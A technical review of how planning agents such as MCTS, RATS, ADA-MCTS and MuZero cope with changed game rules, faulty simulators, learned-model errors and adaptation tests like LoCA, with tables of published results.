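Shallow search doesn't always solve this problem, however. In the chest example, even the three-step search would have headed for the door if its value network had been outdated.

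### Video game agents with a faulty simulator

Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, directly tested the effect of a wrong simulator. They took six planners from a competition in which agents play unfamiliar video games with a simulator but no description of the rules, and have 40 milliseconds per move. Four had won rounds of the competition, and the other two, OLMCTS and RHGA, were simple examples supplied with the software. Each planner played each of four games 500 times, including versions of *Space Invaders* and *Seaquest*.

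Pérez-Liébana and colleagues corrupted the agent's actions by giving each one a 25% chance of being replaced with a different, random action. They did this in the real game, in the simulator or in both. The table shows the percentage of games won.

| Agent | No noise | Noise in both | Noise in game only | Noise in simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMCTS | 82.5 | 74.8 | 68.5 | 83.1 |
| YOLOBOT | 72.7 | 53.7 | 49.8 | 64.1 |
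| RHGA | 78.1 | 53.7 | 42.2 | 57.0 |
| YBCRIBER | 89.4 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 77.2 |
| Return42 | 81.6 | 50.7 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| OLETS | 89.0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 63.8 |

OLMCTS, a plain Monte Carlo tree search, degraded least. It lost 14 percentage points when the game was noisy and the simulator wasn't, while OLETS, which had won the 2014 competition, lost 49. (YOLOBOT's fall of 23 points looks modest partly because it almost never won *Seaquest* to begin with.)

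Pérez-Liébana and colleagues conclude that the agents cope better with noise in the simulator than with noise in the game, but their comparison mixes two effects, because a noisy game is also harder. Holding the game fixed isolates the effect of a wrong simulator. Agents in the noisy game did about 8 points worse on average when their simulator left out the noise, while agents in the quiet game did about 18 points worse when their simulator added noise that the game didn't have. Most of the drop in performance in the "game only" column therefore came from the game itself, and a simulator that was too pessimistic did more harm than one that was too optimistic.

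OLMCTS is the exception, since noise in the simulator did not hurt its performance. It evaluates positions only by score and by whether the game is won or lost, and it stores its averages by sequence of moves, rerunning the simulator each time. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues credit the simple evaluation, but that can't be the whole explanation, because RHGA uses the same evaluation and lost 36 points when the game had noise and its simulator did not. RHGA evolves fixed sequences of seven moves, and under this noise only about 13% of them run as planned. OLMCTS averages over many continuations of each first move, which probably makes its choice depend less on any one of them.

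### Noticing that the rules have changed

None of those agents checked whether its simulator was wrong. Keplinger and colleagues split that job between a monitor, which detects a change, and a model updater, which works out the new rules. Planning research has mostly skipped detection. Of the eleven earlier approaches in their survey table, three use tree search, and all three assume that somebody tells the agent when a change has happened.

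An obvious way to detect a rule change is to compare the next state the simulator predicted with the one that followed. In a deterministic game, one mismatch proves that the rules have changed, though the agent has to run into the change first. Detection takes longer in a game with chance moves. Suppose an agent on ice normally moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time, and this falls to 40%. Even if the agent knows which new value to test for, it needs about 16 moves on average before the evidence favours the change by 20 to 1. If the rate falls only to 60%, it needs about 130 moves. On a four-by-four lake that an agent can cross in six moves, the game will usually end before the agent has enough evidence.

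*Monte Carlo Tree Search in the Presence of Transition Uncertainty* (Kohankhaki, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2023) uses mismatches to steer the search instead of correcting the simulator. After every real move, the agent records the squared difference between the predicted and actual states. A neural network learns to predict this error for other moves, and the search explores moves with higher predicted error less. In the selection step, it multiplies the exploration bonus in the UCT formula by $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ increases with a move's predicted error relative to its alternatives. The search applies similar weights when it adds positions, simulates from them and backs up the results. If nothing has changed, every bonus shrinks by the same fraction, so this part of the method does little more than slightly lower the exploration constant.

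In a miniature *Space Invaders*, Kohankhaki and colleagues disabled firing in five of the ten positions the player can occupy. A planner with the new rules scored 18.4 on average, and one with the old rules scored 16.3. When they told the agent exactly where its simulator was wrong, but not what the right rules were, most versions of the method beat the planner with the new rules. This was possible only because that planner played some way short of perfectly. An agent that has to find the errors itself starts out as an ordinary planner with the old rules, and its network first trains after 5,000 real moves. That is too slow for a change halfway through a short game, but it may be quicker than relearning the rules. In a small test environment, Kohankhaki and colleagues found it much easier to learn where a simulator is wrong than to learn the correct transitions.

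### Planning for the worst change within a limit

An agent can also prepare for changes it has not yet seen. *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lecarpentier and Rachelson, 2019) studies rules that drift gradually during an episode. The agent receives a correct model of the current rules before each move, so it doesn't have to detect changes itself. But the rules may drift further before it finishes carrying out its plan, and an ordinary planner doesn't account for this.

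Their algorithm, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), assumes a limit $L$ on how far the transitions can move per step. It measures the movement with the Wasserstein distance, which counts both how much probability shifts and how far. The search works as follows:

- It builds a tree in which the agent's choices alternate with the environment's responses.
- For a response $k$ steps ahead, it considers every set of transitions within a distance $Lk$ of the current one and uses the worst. Lecarpentier and Rachelson show that this amounts to shifting probability towards the worst next state until the limit is reached.
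- It also lowers the expected reward by the most it could have fallen in $k$ steps.
- At the agent's own choices, it takes the best value.

Suppose a move is currently certain to lead to a cell worth 0.8, next to a hole worth −1. If $L$ is 0.1 and the move is three steps away, RATS shifts 30% of the probability to the hole, and the move's value falls to $0.7 \times 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.26$, before any deduction for rewards.

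Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a grid with two goals, each across a bridge lined with holes. The goal on the right is closer, but that route is riskier if the surface becomes slippery. Nothing is slippery at the start, and then one or both bridges become slippery. An ordinary planner that used the current rules always went right at the start, while RATS always went left. RATS did better than the ordinary planner when only the right-hand bridge became slippery, and worse when only the left-hand one did. Its average over the worst 5% of games was always the highest, even compared with a planner that knew how the rules would change.

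The search takes a lot of computation because finding the worst case means considering every state and action at every level of the tree. In *Act as You Learn*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) could search only three steps deep with RATS, and each decision still took 20 to 25 seconds on small grids. They also found that caution can lower scores. When they made three slippery grids completely safe without updating the rules RATS used, it scored 0 on all three, while plain tree search with the same outdated rules scored between 0.73 and 0.99.

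### Worst cases inside Monte Carlo tree search

Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, put the same kind of caution into MCTS, which doesn't have to build the full tree. Their search counts how often each next state follows each action in the simulator. It then considers every distribution within a fixed distance $\rho$ of those frequencies, called the ambiguity set $\mathcal P$, and backs up the worst one:

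$$Q(s,a) = R_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s')$$

$R_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest expected reward within a similar set. If the next state is worth 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, a total-variation distance of 0.1 lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.6. The value of a state then combines the values of its actions in a power mean,

$$V(s) = \left(\sum_a \frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\,Q(s,a)^p\right)^{1/p}$$

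With $p = 1$, this is the usual average over visits. A larger $p$ gives more weight to the better actions.

Dam and colleagues prove that the error in the value at the root shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ simulations, the same rate as for standard MCTS. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many simulations. But the search converges to the worst-case value within the ambiguity set, which may be far from the move's value in the actual game. The guarantee also does not cover rules outside the set.

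In the experiments, the simulator differed from the game from the start, and neither changed during play. The cautious agent doesn't detect the difference and is always equally cautious. On Frozen Lake, moves failed 30% of the time in the simulator. When they failed 50% of the time in the real game, standard search reached the goal in 7% of games and the cautious versions in 8% to 20%, depending on how they measured distance. In a gambling game, standard search tended to make large single bets when the simulator's odds were favourable, and did very badly when the real odds were lower. The cautious versions made smaller bets. In a financial game about when to exercise an option, standard search planned for a 50% chance of a price rise. When the real chance was 80%, its return fell from about 5 to almost nothing, while the cautious versions' returns stayed roughly level.

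The Frozen Lake results also cover the case where the rules have not changed, and the cautious versions seem to do better there too. With a failure rate of 30% in both the simulator and the game, standard MCTS succeeded in 10% of games and the two best cautious versions in 32% and 35%. Dam and colleagues suggest that caution leads to more reliable decisions even when the model is right. But with a correct simulator and enough search, standard MCTS should find the best policy, so its 10% score mainly shows that it had not searched enough. Too little search may also explain some of the cautious versions' advantage under changed rules.

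### Cautious at first, bolder later

Luo and colleagues propose Adaptive MCTS (ADA-MCTS), in which the agent becomes less cautious as it learns. They assume a single abrupt change. The agent is told that the rules have changed but not how, so this method also leaves out detection.

The agent keeps its old model and trains a new one, starting from the old network's weights. Both are Bayesian neural networks, which hold a range of plausible weights instead of one fixed set. Sampling several sets of weights gives several predictions for the same move, and these yield two measures of uncertainty:

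- **Epistemic uncertainty** is how much the predictions disagree with each other. It is high where the agent has little experience of the new rules, and more data reduces it.
- **Aleatoric uncertainty** is how random each prediction says the outcome is, averaged over many states. It comes from the game itself, like slipping on ice, and more data doesn't remove it.

At every simulated step, the search compares the new model with the old one on both measures. If neither measure has risen by more than a set threshold, the search samples the next state from the new model. Otherwise, it assumes the worst next state possible under the old model. A single search can therefore use the new model in familiar parts of the game and plan for the worst case elsewhere.

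Luo and colleagues set the threshold for aleatoric uncertainty to zero, so the agent drops its caution only if the new game looks no more random than the old one. If the ice has become more slippery, the agent should remain cautious however much it learns. In the published procedure, the new model trains only between episodes, so during the first game after a change the agent can rely only on its old model and its caution.

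Luo and colleagues trained the agent on three grids where it moved as intended 70% of the time, then changed that percentage. The table shows some of the average discounted scores.

| Grid and new level of control | Plain MCTS, old rules | RATS, old rules | ADA-MCTS | Plain MCTS, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking, 40% | −0.52 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Cliff Walking, 100% | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
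| Frozen Lake, 40% | −0.89 | 0.26 | 0.43 | −0.88 |
| Frozen Lake, 90% | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Frozen Lake, 100% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Bridge, 50% | −0.50 | −0.59 | −0.50 | −0.44 |
| Bridge, 100% | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.73 |

ADA-MCTS also beat RATS in 16 of the 18 settings when RATS had the new rules, although several of those margins are within the error bars. ADA-MCTS took four to seven seconds per decision. On the bridge, where every route is dangerous, caution did not clearly help.

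The table also shows that an outdated simulator isn't always the reason a planner does badly. In Cliff Walking at 40% control, giving plain MCTS the new rules raised its score by more than 1. On the lake at 40%, doing so made almost no difference, so the problem there was how plain MCTS handles risk.

When the grids became safe, ADA-MCTS recovered much of the score that RATS lost, but it still scored 0.2 to 0.55 below a plain search that had never updated its rules. The only evidence for an unchanged game is a bridge result labelled with the original 70%. There, ADA-MCTS scored −0.08, the same as plain MCTS with its old model, and RATS scored −0.21.

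### The same methods on a shared benchmark

Keplinger and colleagues, including Luo and Zhang, ran these planners on similar grids in NS-Gym. In one set of tests, they changed the agent's level of control once without notifying it. Scores here are undiscounted.

| Grid and new level of control | Plain MCTS | AlphaZero | RATS | ADA-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, 40% | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
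| Frozen Lake, 80% | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Bridge, 40% | −0.58 | −0.26 | −0.98 | −0.54 |
| Bridge, 80% | 0.64 | 0.92 | −0.01 | 0.46 |
| Cliff Walking, 40% | −1,594 | −544 | −778 | −1,503 |
| Cliff Walking, 80% | −774 | 64 | −232 | −524 |

Caution helped again on the lake. But in Cliff Walking, where ADA-MCTS had done well in its own tests, it ranked near the bottom, and AlphaZero beat both cautious planners even though it used old networks and simulated the old rules. The difference in scoring may explain part of this, since a long, careful route incurs a penalty on every step and discounting gives less weight to the later ones. The ranking of these methods depends heavily on the game and on how the reward is counted.

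In a second set of tests, Keplinger and colleagues kept changing the rules during the episode, which shows how much an up-to-date simulator helps. In CartPole, where the pole's mass kept changing, plain MCTS scored 149 with the original rules and 703 when it received the current ones before each move. Policy-Augmented MCTS mixes search with old action values, and with the lowest weight on those values, its score rose from 109 to 1,392. On the grids, the current rules made much less difference to plain MCTS. AlphaZero did worse with the current rules in two of the four environments, falling from 251 to 204 in CartPole and from a perfect 1.0 to 0.6 on the bridge.

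## What do learned models get wrong outside the situations they were trained on?

A learned model is reliable mainly for the kinds of moves the agent made in training. For other moves, its predictions can be badly wrong even if no rule has changed. A planner tends to choose moves that the model overrates, because it searches for the highest predicted value. These errors are also hard to repair, because a learned model has no line of code for a particular rule that a programmer could edit, such as the line in a simulator that controls whether a door is locked.

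### Models that only have to predict value

MuZero's training never asks its model for the next board or screen, only for rewards, values and move choices. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, supplies a theory of such models. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates. A Bellman update takes a guess $v$ at how good each state is and revises it by looking one step ahead under a policy $\pi$:

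$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[\,r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

Here $r$ gives the rewards and $p$ the transition probabilities. A learned model replaces both with its own predictions. If the result is the same for every policy and function in the two sets, the model is as good as the real game for evaluating those policies. This is useful because, as *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) explains, the model can leave out anything unrelated to the task, such as the scenery in a video game.

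The weakness is in the same formula, which multiplies the prediction for each action by $\pi(a|s)$, the probability that the policy takes that action. If no policy in the set ever takes an action, the predictions for that action are multiplied by zero and can take any value without changing the sum.

For example, at a fork in a game, going right may be worth 0.6, while going left leads into a pit and is worth 0. If the agent always went right in training, its model has no data about going left, and its network might happen to predict a value of 0.9 for it. This model fits every game the agent has played, and it is value equivalent for the policy "always go right". But a search that tries going left will choose it, because the predicted 0.9 is higher than 0.6.

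Whether the search tries going left depends on the prior policy. With an even prior, a search using the PUCT formula tries left within four simulations and then stays with it. If the prior gives left a probability of only 1% and untried moves start with a value of 0, the search needs about 2,150 simulations to try left and about 4,300 to make it the most-visited move. A planner with a budget of 50 or 800 simulations therefore goes right, and its play looks competent.

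If the path on the right is blocked after training, the agent has to estimate the value of going left, which training never required the model to get right. The hidden state may also lack information that a new rule depends on. If the colour of a door never affected the reward, training did not require the model to record it, and the agent would find it very hard to plan for a new rule about red doors.

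He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) note in *What model does MuZero learn?* that value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only if it covers every deterministic policy. MuZero learns only from its own games, so they tested how far its model falls short.

### Comparing MuZero's model with the real game

He and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on Atari Breakout. For a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards $r$ from the real game with the rewards $u$ that the model predicted:

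$$\text{error} = \left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\,\right|$$

When the model evaluated the agent's own way of playing, its error was close to zero over a few steps but grew with the horizon, even within the five or ten steps that training covered. He et al. also tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. In all three games, the model was less accurate for sequences the agent was less likely to play.

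Models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits search, because searching deeper in a model won't find a good policy if the model gives it a low value.

To test this directly, He and colleagues ran the same tree search with the learned model and with the true dynamics, trying both the prior policy and a uniform prior in each case. They replaced the value network with random play inside the model so that the results would depend on the model itself.

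With a uniform prior, search using the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than search using the true dynamics, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior policy, search using the learned model did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the improvement was much smaller than with the true dynamics, and it never did better than the policy alone in Breakout.

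When MuZero searched without its prior policy, running more simulations soon made up for the loss if the search used the true dynamics, but mostly didn't if it used the learned model, except in Breakout. According to He and colleagues, the prior therefore not only saves time but also keeps the search on action sequences where the model is accurate. Their Cart Pole results support this, since the model's errors along the simulated paths were smaller when the prior guided the search.

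Removing the value network makes this a harsher test than ordinary play. Throughout training, the complete agents did much better with search than with the prior alone.

Still, the result matters for rule changes. A planner with the correct new simulator can override an outdated prior by running some extra simulations, but a planner with a learned model can't. If it follows the old prior, it keeps considering the old moves, and if it departs from the prior, it relies on the model where the model is least accurate.

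### Why MuZero plays well anyway

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a network that turns MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. They trained agents to play Go on a 9-by-9 board, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. The predicted boards stayed accurate for a few moves but were blurry by the 20th. The Atari pictures deteriorated faster, particularly for small moving objects such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman.

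Some positions in the Gomoku search trees were impossible, with stones placed on occupied points or play continuing after one side had won. This did surprisingly little harm, because the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. Errors were generally larger in positions from early in training, which the finished agent seldom reaches. The rules are the same in those positions, so unfamiliarity alone is enough to make the model less accurate.

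Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strength to averaging its value estimates. In Go, the estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging them over 15 or 30 steps removed much of the error. In Pong, most errors went in one direction, and averaging over more steps made no difference.

The effect of extra search also varied by game. More simulations helped in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands. Learned models seem to work unusually well in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero kept up with a search using a perfect simulator even when it searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

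Those results are all for unchanged rules. As with AlphaZero, averaging can't remove errors that a rule change pushes in the same direction.

### Does search help on new levels?

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) measured what search contributes to MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and simulated robots. Most of the benefit came from search during training. Agents that searched in training but played directly from the prior policy reached a median of 90% of the full agent's score. In a separate comparison, search during play added 7.4 percentage points. Raising the number of simulations to 625, several times the usual number on most tasks, lowered the median score by 4.7 points.

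Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Ms. Pacman and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, scores rose very slightly as the number of simulations increased to 125, then fell sharply. With the true simulator, the gains were larger, and scores only began to fall at 3,125 simulations. But even with the true simulator, the agents did much worse than agents trained directly on the new mazes.

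The true simulator didn't solve the problem because the value network and the prior policy were also outside the range of their training. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the prior, scores collapsed even with the true simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each action once and pick the one with the highest value. Doing this scored much worse than following the prior without any search, probably because the value network is inaccurate for actions the agent rarely takes.

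Hamrick and colleagues conclude that if the value network and prior policy fail in new situations, search fails too, and if they work there, it isn't clear that the agent needs a model. The first claim is too strong for small games with known rules. On the slippery frozen lake, a search that used the new rules and no networks did far better than either old network-based agent. But it had the correct simulator, which an agent with a learned model doesn't have.

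A year later, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) got more encouraging results in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They trained each agent on 500 levels per game in Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate new levels automatically. They also used Meta-World, where a robot arm learns 10 or 45 tasks and then faces new ones with different rewards. The comparison agent used Q-learning, a model-free method, with the same network design. The table shows results without further training.

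| Agent | New Procgen levels (normalised score) | New tasks after 10 | New tasks after 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.36 | 6.8% | 10.8% |
| MuZero | 0.50 | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| MuZero, also trained to reconstruct images | 0.57 | 25.0% | 18.5% |

MuZero's advantage on new levels came only partly from planning. When Anand and colleagues trained the Q-learning agent to predict values five steps ahead, without planning, its score rose to 0.45, closing nearly two thirds of the gap with MuZero. Learning to predict seems to have given the agent a better description of the game, whether or not it used the predictions to plan.

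Image reconstruction is a form of self-supervised training, in which the agent learns from its observations as well as from rewards. Two other versions, which trained the model to predict or recognise future hidden states, did even better on Procgen, scoring 0.63 and 0.64. In pictures from the game Chaser, ordinary MuZero kept the character's exact position only for the current moment, while the version with reconstruction could predict it several steps ahead. This suggests that a model that only has to predict value may leave out details that matter on a new level. Self-supervision also required variety in the training levels, and it barely helped when there were only ten.

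It didn't help much with new rewards either. MuZero succeeded 97.6% of the time on its ten training tasks but only 26.5% on new ones. Anand and colleagues suggest that its model may mostly capture features that mattered for the old rewards. The agent also has to discover what the new reward is, and a better model of movement doesn't contain that information.

*Before We Adapt* (2026) found similar weaknesses in Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, two other methods that learn a model, when it tested them in rooms they had not seen. When the observations gave the agent's global position and direction, prediction errors rose in the new rooms, especially at positions far outside the training range. How much they rose depended strongly on what the observations contained, such as positions or distances to nearby obstacles.

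Planning with a learned model can fail when a task's appearance changes, even if its rules stay the same. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for testing such models, reports that planning success fell sharply for most of them after mild changes in colour, size or shape. When only the agent's colour changed, success rates were between 8% and 18%.

### Planning towards the model's mistakes

Errors in a learned model do more damage when a planner uses the model's predictions to choose between plans. Suppose every plan is worth 0.5 and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction averages about 0.65 among ten plans and about 0.82 among 1,000, even though the chosen plan is still worth 0.5. If the most overestimated plans are also worse than the rest, searching longer makes the agent play worse, which is called model exploitation.

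*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ under the real transitions $T$, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \qquad\text{and}\qquad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

A learned model reverses a pair of policies when it ranks the one that is really worse higher. If the agent can choose among all policies, including ones that change over time, a model that doesn't rank policies exactly as the real game does must reverse at least one pair, unless it rates them all the same.

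This may matter little in practice, because the two policies in the reversed pair could differ by a tiny amount or be ones no planner would consider. The paper therefore also defines a version with a tolerance, and uses Lobel and Parr's bound on value errors to derive a planning horizon within which exploitation can't exceed that tolerance.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) provides evidence of how often exploitation happens in practice. Tian and colleagues tested planners with three published world models (learned models of an environment). Most of the tests used a planning method that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 that the model predicts will end closest to the goal, samples new ones around them, and repeats this 30 times. They ran the plan from every round in the real simulator.

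In the Wall task, the agent has to get through a door into another room. Its plans succeeded on 56% of problems after 11 rounds of planning, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even as the model predicted better and better results. In every case where a failed final plan could be compared with an earlier successful one, the model predicted a better result for the failed plan. Seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner ended up failing between 14% and 68% of the problems they had already solved. The other six ended up failing at most 8%.

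The model's own predictions hardly helped identify the bad plans. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predicted distance from the goal scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on a robot-arm task. Restricting actions to the range in the training data helped on Wall but not on the robot-arm task, where unusual combinations of actions within that range were enough to cause wrong predictions.

A more effective remedy was to check each plan's actions against the states the model predicted for them. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate, from two successive predicted states, the total movement produced by the actions between them. The planner then penalised plans whose actions didn't match this estimate. On Wall, this raised the success rate after 30 rounds from 39% to 76%, with almost no extra planning time.

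However, the problem is probably smaller than it appears in Wall. The bad plans there exploited position labels in the training data that didn't match the images, and a model retrained on corrected labels reached 82%. With the robot arm, the longer search lowered success only from 68% to 64%. The agent also carried out each plan in these tests without replanning, so it had no chance to recover.

Stronger optimisation doesn't always make a planner exploit the model's errors more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners on a navigation task. All of them overestimated returns by about 2 points, partly because of how the value estimate was fitted. A planner that used the model's gradients to improve its plans overestimated returns about as much as one that relied on random sampling.

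One way to limit how much a planner exploits its model's errors is to give it less freedom. *CriticJEPA* (2026) uses the model mainly to judge plans that come from elsewhere, and allows only short corrections to them. MuZero's prior policy has a similar effect. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) instead trains the model on trajectories its own planner produces, so that it learns what really happens when the agent follows a plan that looked good. MuZero's ordinary training already does some of this, because its games come from its own search, but it corrects only the errors that showed up under the old rules.

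### Attacks on what the agent sees

An attacker can also push an agent into unfamiliar situations without changing the game. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks on the images an agent receives. The attacker can change each pixel by a limited amount during play, but can't alter the rules, the rewards or the trained agent. In the strongest attacks on Atari agents, the limit was between 8 and 26 brightness levels out of 255. WMAttack searches automatically for the most damaging attack method and settings for each task.

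The main target was DreamerV3. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes how this agent learns its policy from imagined sequences of hidden states inside a learned model. When it plays, it acts directly from that policy, so it isn't a planner. DreamerV2 and IRIS, two other targets, also act without planning, while TD-MPC2 plans before it acts.

Guo and colleagues measured damage as the fall in score relative to the normal score:

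$$D = \frac{J_{\text{clean}} - J_{\text{attacked}}}{|J_{\text{clean}}| + 1}$$

A value near 1 means the agent lost almost all of its score, and the value can exceed 1 if the agent's score under attack is negative.

| Agent | Tasks | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 26 Atari games | 1.034 |
| DreamerV3 | 20 control tasks | 0.682 |
| DreamerV2 | 10 Atari games | 0.539 |
| DreamerV2 | 10 control tasks | 0.397 |
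| IRIS | 10 Atari games | 0.550 |
| TD-MPC2 | 10 control tasks | 0.621 |

The Atari average for DreamerV3 is misleading because one game, Private Eye, had a drop of 7.146. Without it, the average is 0.79. The median is about 0.81, so the attacks were still very damaging in most games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the drop was 1.97, roughly what a fall from almost 20 to −21 would give. Freeway had a drop of zero even though the attack changed about half of the agent's actions, but the agent may not have been scoring there to begin with.

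Random search over the same attack settings produced an average drop of 0.446 on the Atari games, less than half the drop with WMAttack. Testing an agent with a few standard attacks could therefore make it look much more robust than it is.

Guo and colleagues did not attack comparable agents trained without a learned model, so the results don't show that learning a model makes an agent more vulnerable. The results are also weak evidence on whether planning helps. TD-MPC2, the only planner tested, lost more performance than DreamerV2 on control tasks and slightly less than DreamerV3, but DreamerV3 was tested on twice as many tasks.

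## Do agents that learn a model adapt faster after a change?

Learning a model can help an agent adapt faster, but the best-known agents that learn one failed the main test of fast adaptation. Neural networks that learn a game's rules tend either to mix old data with new or to forget what is still true. Agents that store explicit rules can correct a rule after a single observation, although one such agent still needed up to a million steps to play well again.

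### Why a model should help

Suppose a 20-step corridor leads to a reward that falls from 1 to 0.1 after training. An agent with a learned model may need to reach the end only once to correct the model. It can then recompute the value of every state without taking another step, so it can choose the best route even from places it hasn't visited since the change.

Q-learning, a standard model-free method, stores a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state. After moving from $s$ to $s'$ and receiving a reward $r$, it makes the adjustment

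$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The first visit lowers the value of only the last step in the corridor, the second visit also lowers the step before it, and so on. The value at the entrance doesn't start to fall until the 20th visit. Sarsa(λ), another model-free method, adjusts a whole path at once, but only the path the agent has just walked.

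This argument holds only if the agent can correct one part of its model without damaging the rest, and if its planning carries the correction to every state it affects.

### The LoCA test

The Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test checks whether an agent can do both. van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *The LoCA Regret*, borrowing the idea from experiments that neuroscientists use to detect planning in people and animals. The environment has two terminal states, T1 and T2, at opposite ends. Around T1 is a zone that the agent can enter but not leave. The test works as follows:

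1. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment. Reaching T1 gives a reward of 4, reaching T2 gives 2, and nothing else gives any reward.
2. The reward at T1 falls to 1, and nobody tells the agent. It now starts every training episode inside the zone, so it experiences the new reward but never sees the rest of the environment.
3. From time to time, the experimenters pause learning and test the agent from starting points outside the zone as well.

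This local change reverses the best policy almost everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.97, an agent $d_1$ steps from T1 and $d_2$ steps from T2 should go to T1 before the change if $4 \times 0.97^{d_1} > 2 \times 0.97^{d_2}$, which holds unless T1 is at least 23 steps farther away than T2. After the change, the agent should go to T2 unless T2 is at least 23 steps farther away than T1. In a grid 25 cells long, few cells are that much closer to one than to the other.

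A model-free policy shouldn't be able to pass, because its new experience contains nothing about the places where the experimenters test it.

In the original version, the agent then trained on the new task from all over the environment, and van Seijen and colleagues measured how much of this extra training it needed. If $f_i$ is the share of episodes in test $i$ that end at T2, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests, the score is

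$$\text{regret} = \sum_i (1-f_i)\,\Delta$$

An agent that fails completely for 10,000 steps and then always succeeds has a regret of 10,000, while one that has already adapted has a regret of zero.

### How MuZero did

Van Seijen and colleagues first tried simple methods on a small grid, then tested MuZero on Mountain Car, where a cart with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In their version, the cart reaches T1 at the hilltop and T2 by nearly stopping at the bottom.

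| Environment | Method | Regret (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | Learned model, recomputing all values | 0 |
| Grid | Learned model, updating only the current state's value | 1,720 |
| Grid | Sarsa(λ) | 14,920 |
| Grid | Model that predicts two steps at once | 24,870 |
| Grid | Model that predicts five steps at once | 34,770 |
| Grid | Q-learning | 39,520 |
| Mountain Car | MuZero, best setting | 2,240 |
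| Mountain Car | Sarsa(λ) | 7,300 |

The planner that recomputed every value adapted perfectly, even when it learned its model ten times more slowly. On Mountain Car, MuZero's regret after the change was less than a third of Sarsa(λ)'s. When both learned the new task from scratch, the same MuZero setting had the higher regret, 15,210 against 12,550, so some of what MuZero had learned before the change was clearly useful afterwards.

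But MuZero's regret was still well above zero on a simple task. Increasing its search from 50 simulations per move to 100 made no substantial difference. The result also depended on how much random noise the agent mixed into its prior policy at the root of the search. With half as much noise as in the best setting, regret rose to 5,930, and with three times as much or more, MuZero failed to learn the right policy.

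Models that predict several steps at once can fail because their predictions depend on the agent's old policy. A two-step model predicts where the agent will be two steps after a given action, but the policy chooses the second step. Suppose the old policy always moves the agent towards T1. If the agent takes one step towards T2, the old policy moves it back, so the model predicts that it will end up where it started. Planning with this model never finds the way to T2. MuZero's model predicts one step at a time, so this problem doesn't fully explain MuZero's regret, although the model's accuracy also depends on which moves the policy made in training.

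### Why other agents failed

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, changed the scoring. They argue that any learner can eventually adapt once it revisits the whole environment, so regret mixes planning with other skills, such as exploration. In their version, an agent passes if it earns close to the best possible average return before the change and again after training only inside the zone. They give no verdict on an agent that never mastered the original task. (PlaNet had been in this position in 2020, when it couldn't solve Mountain Car.)

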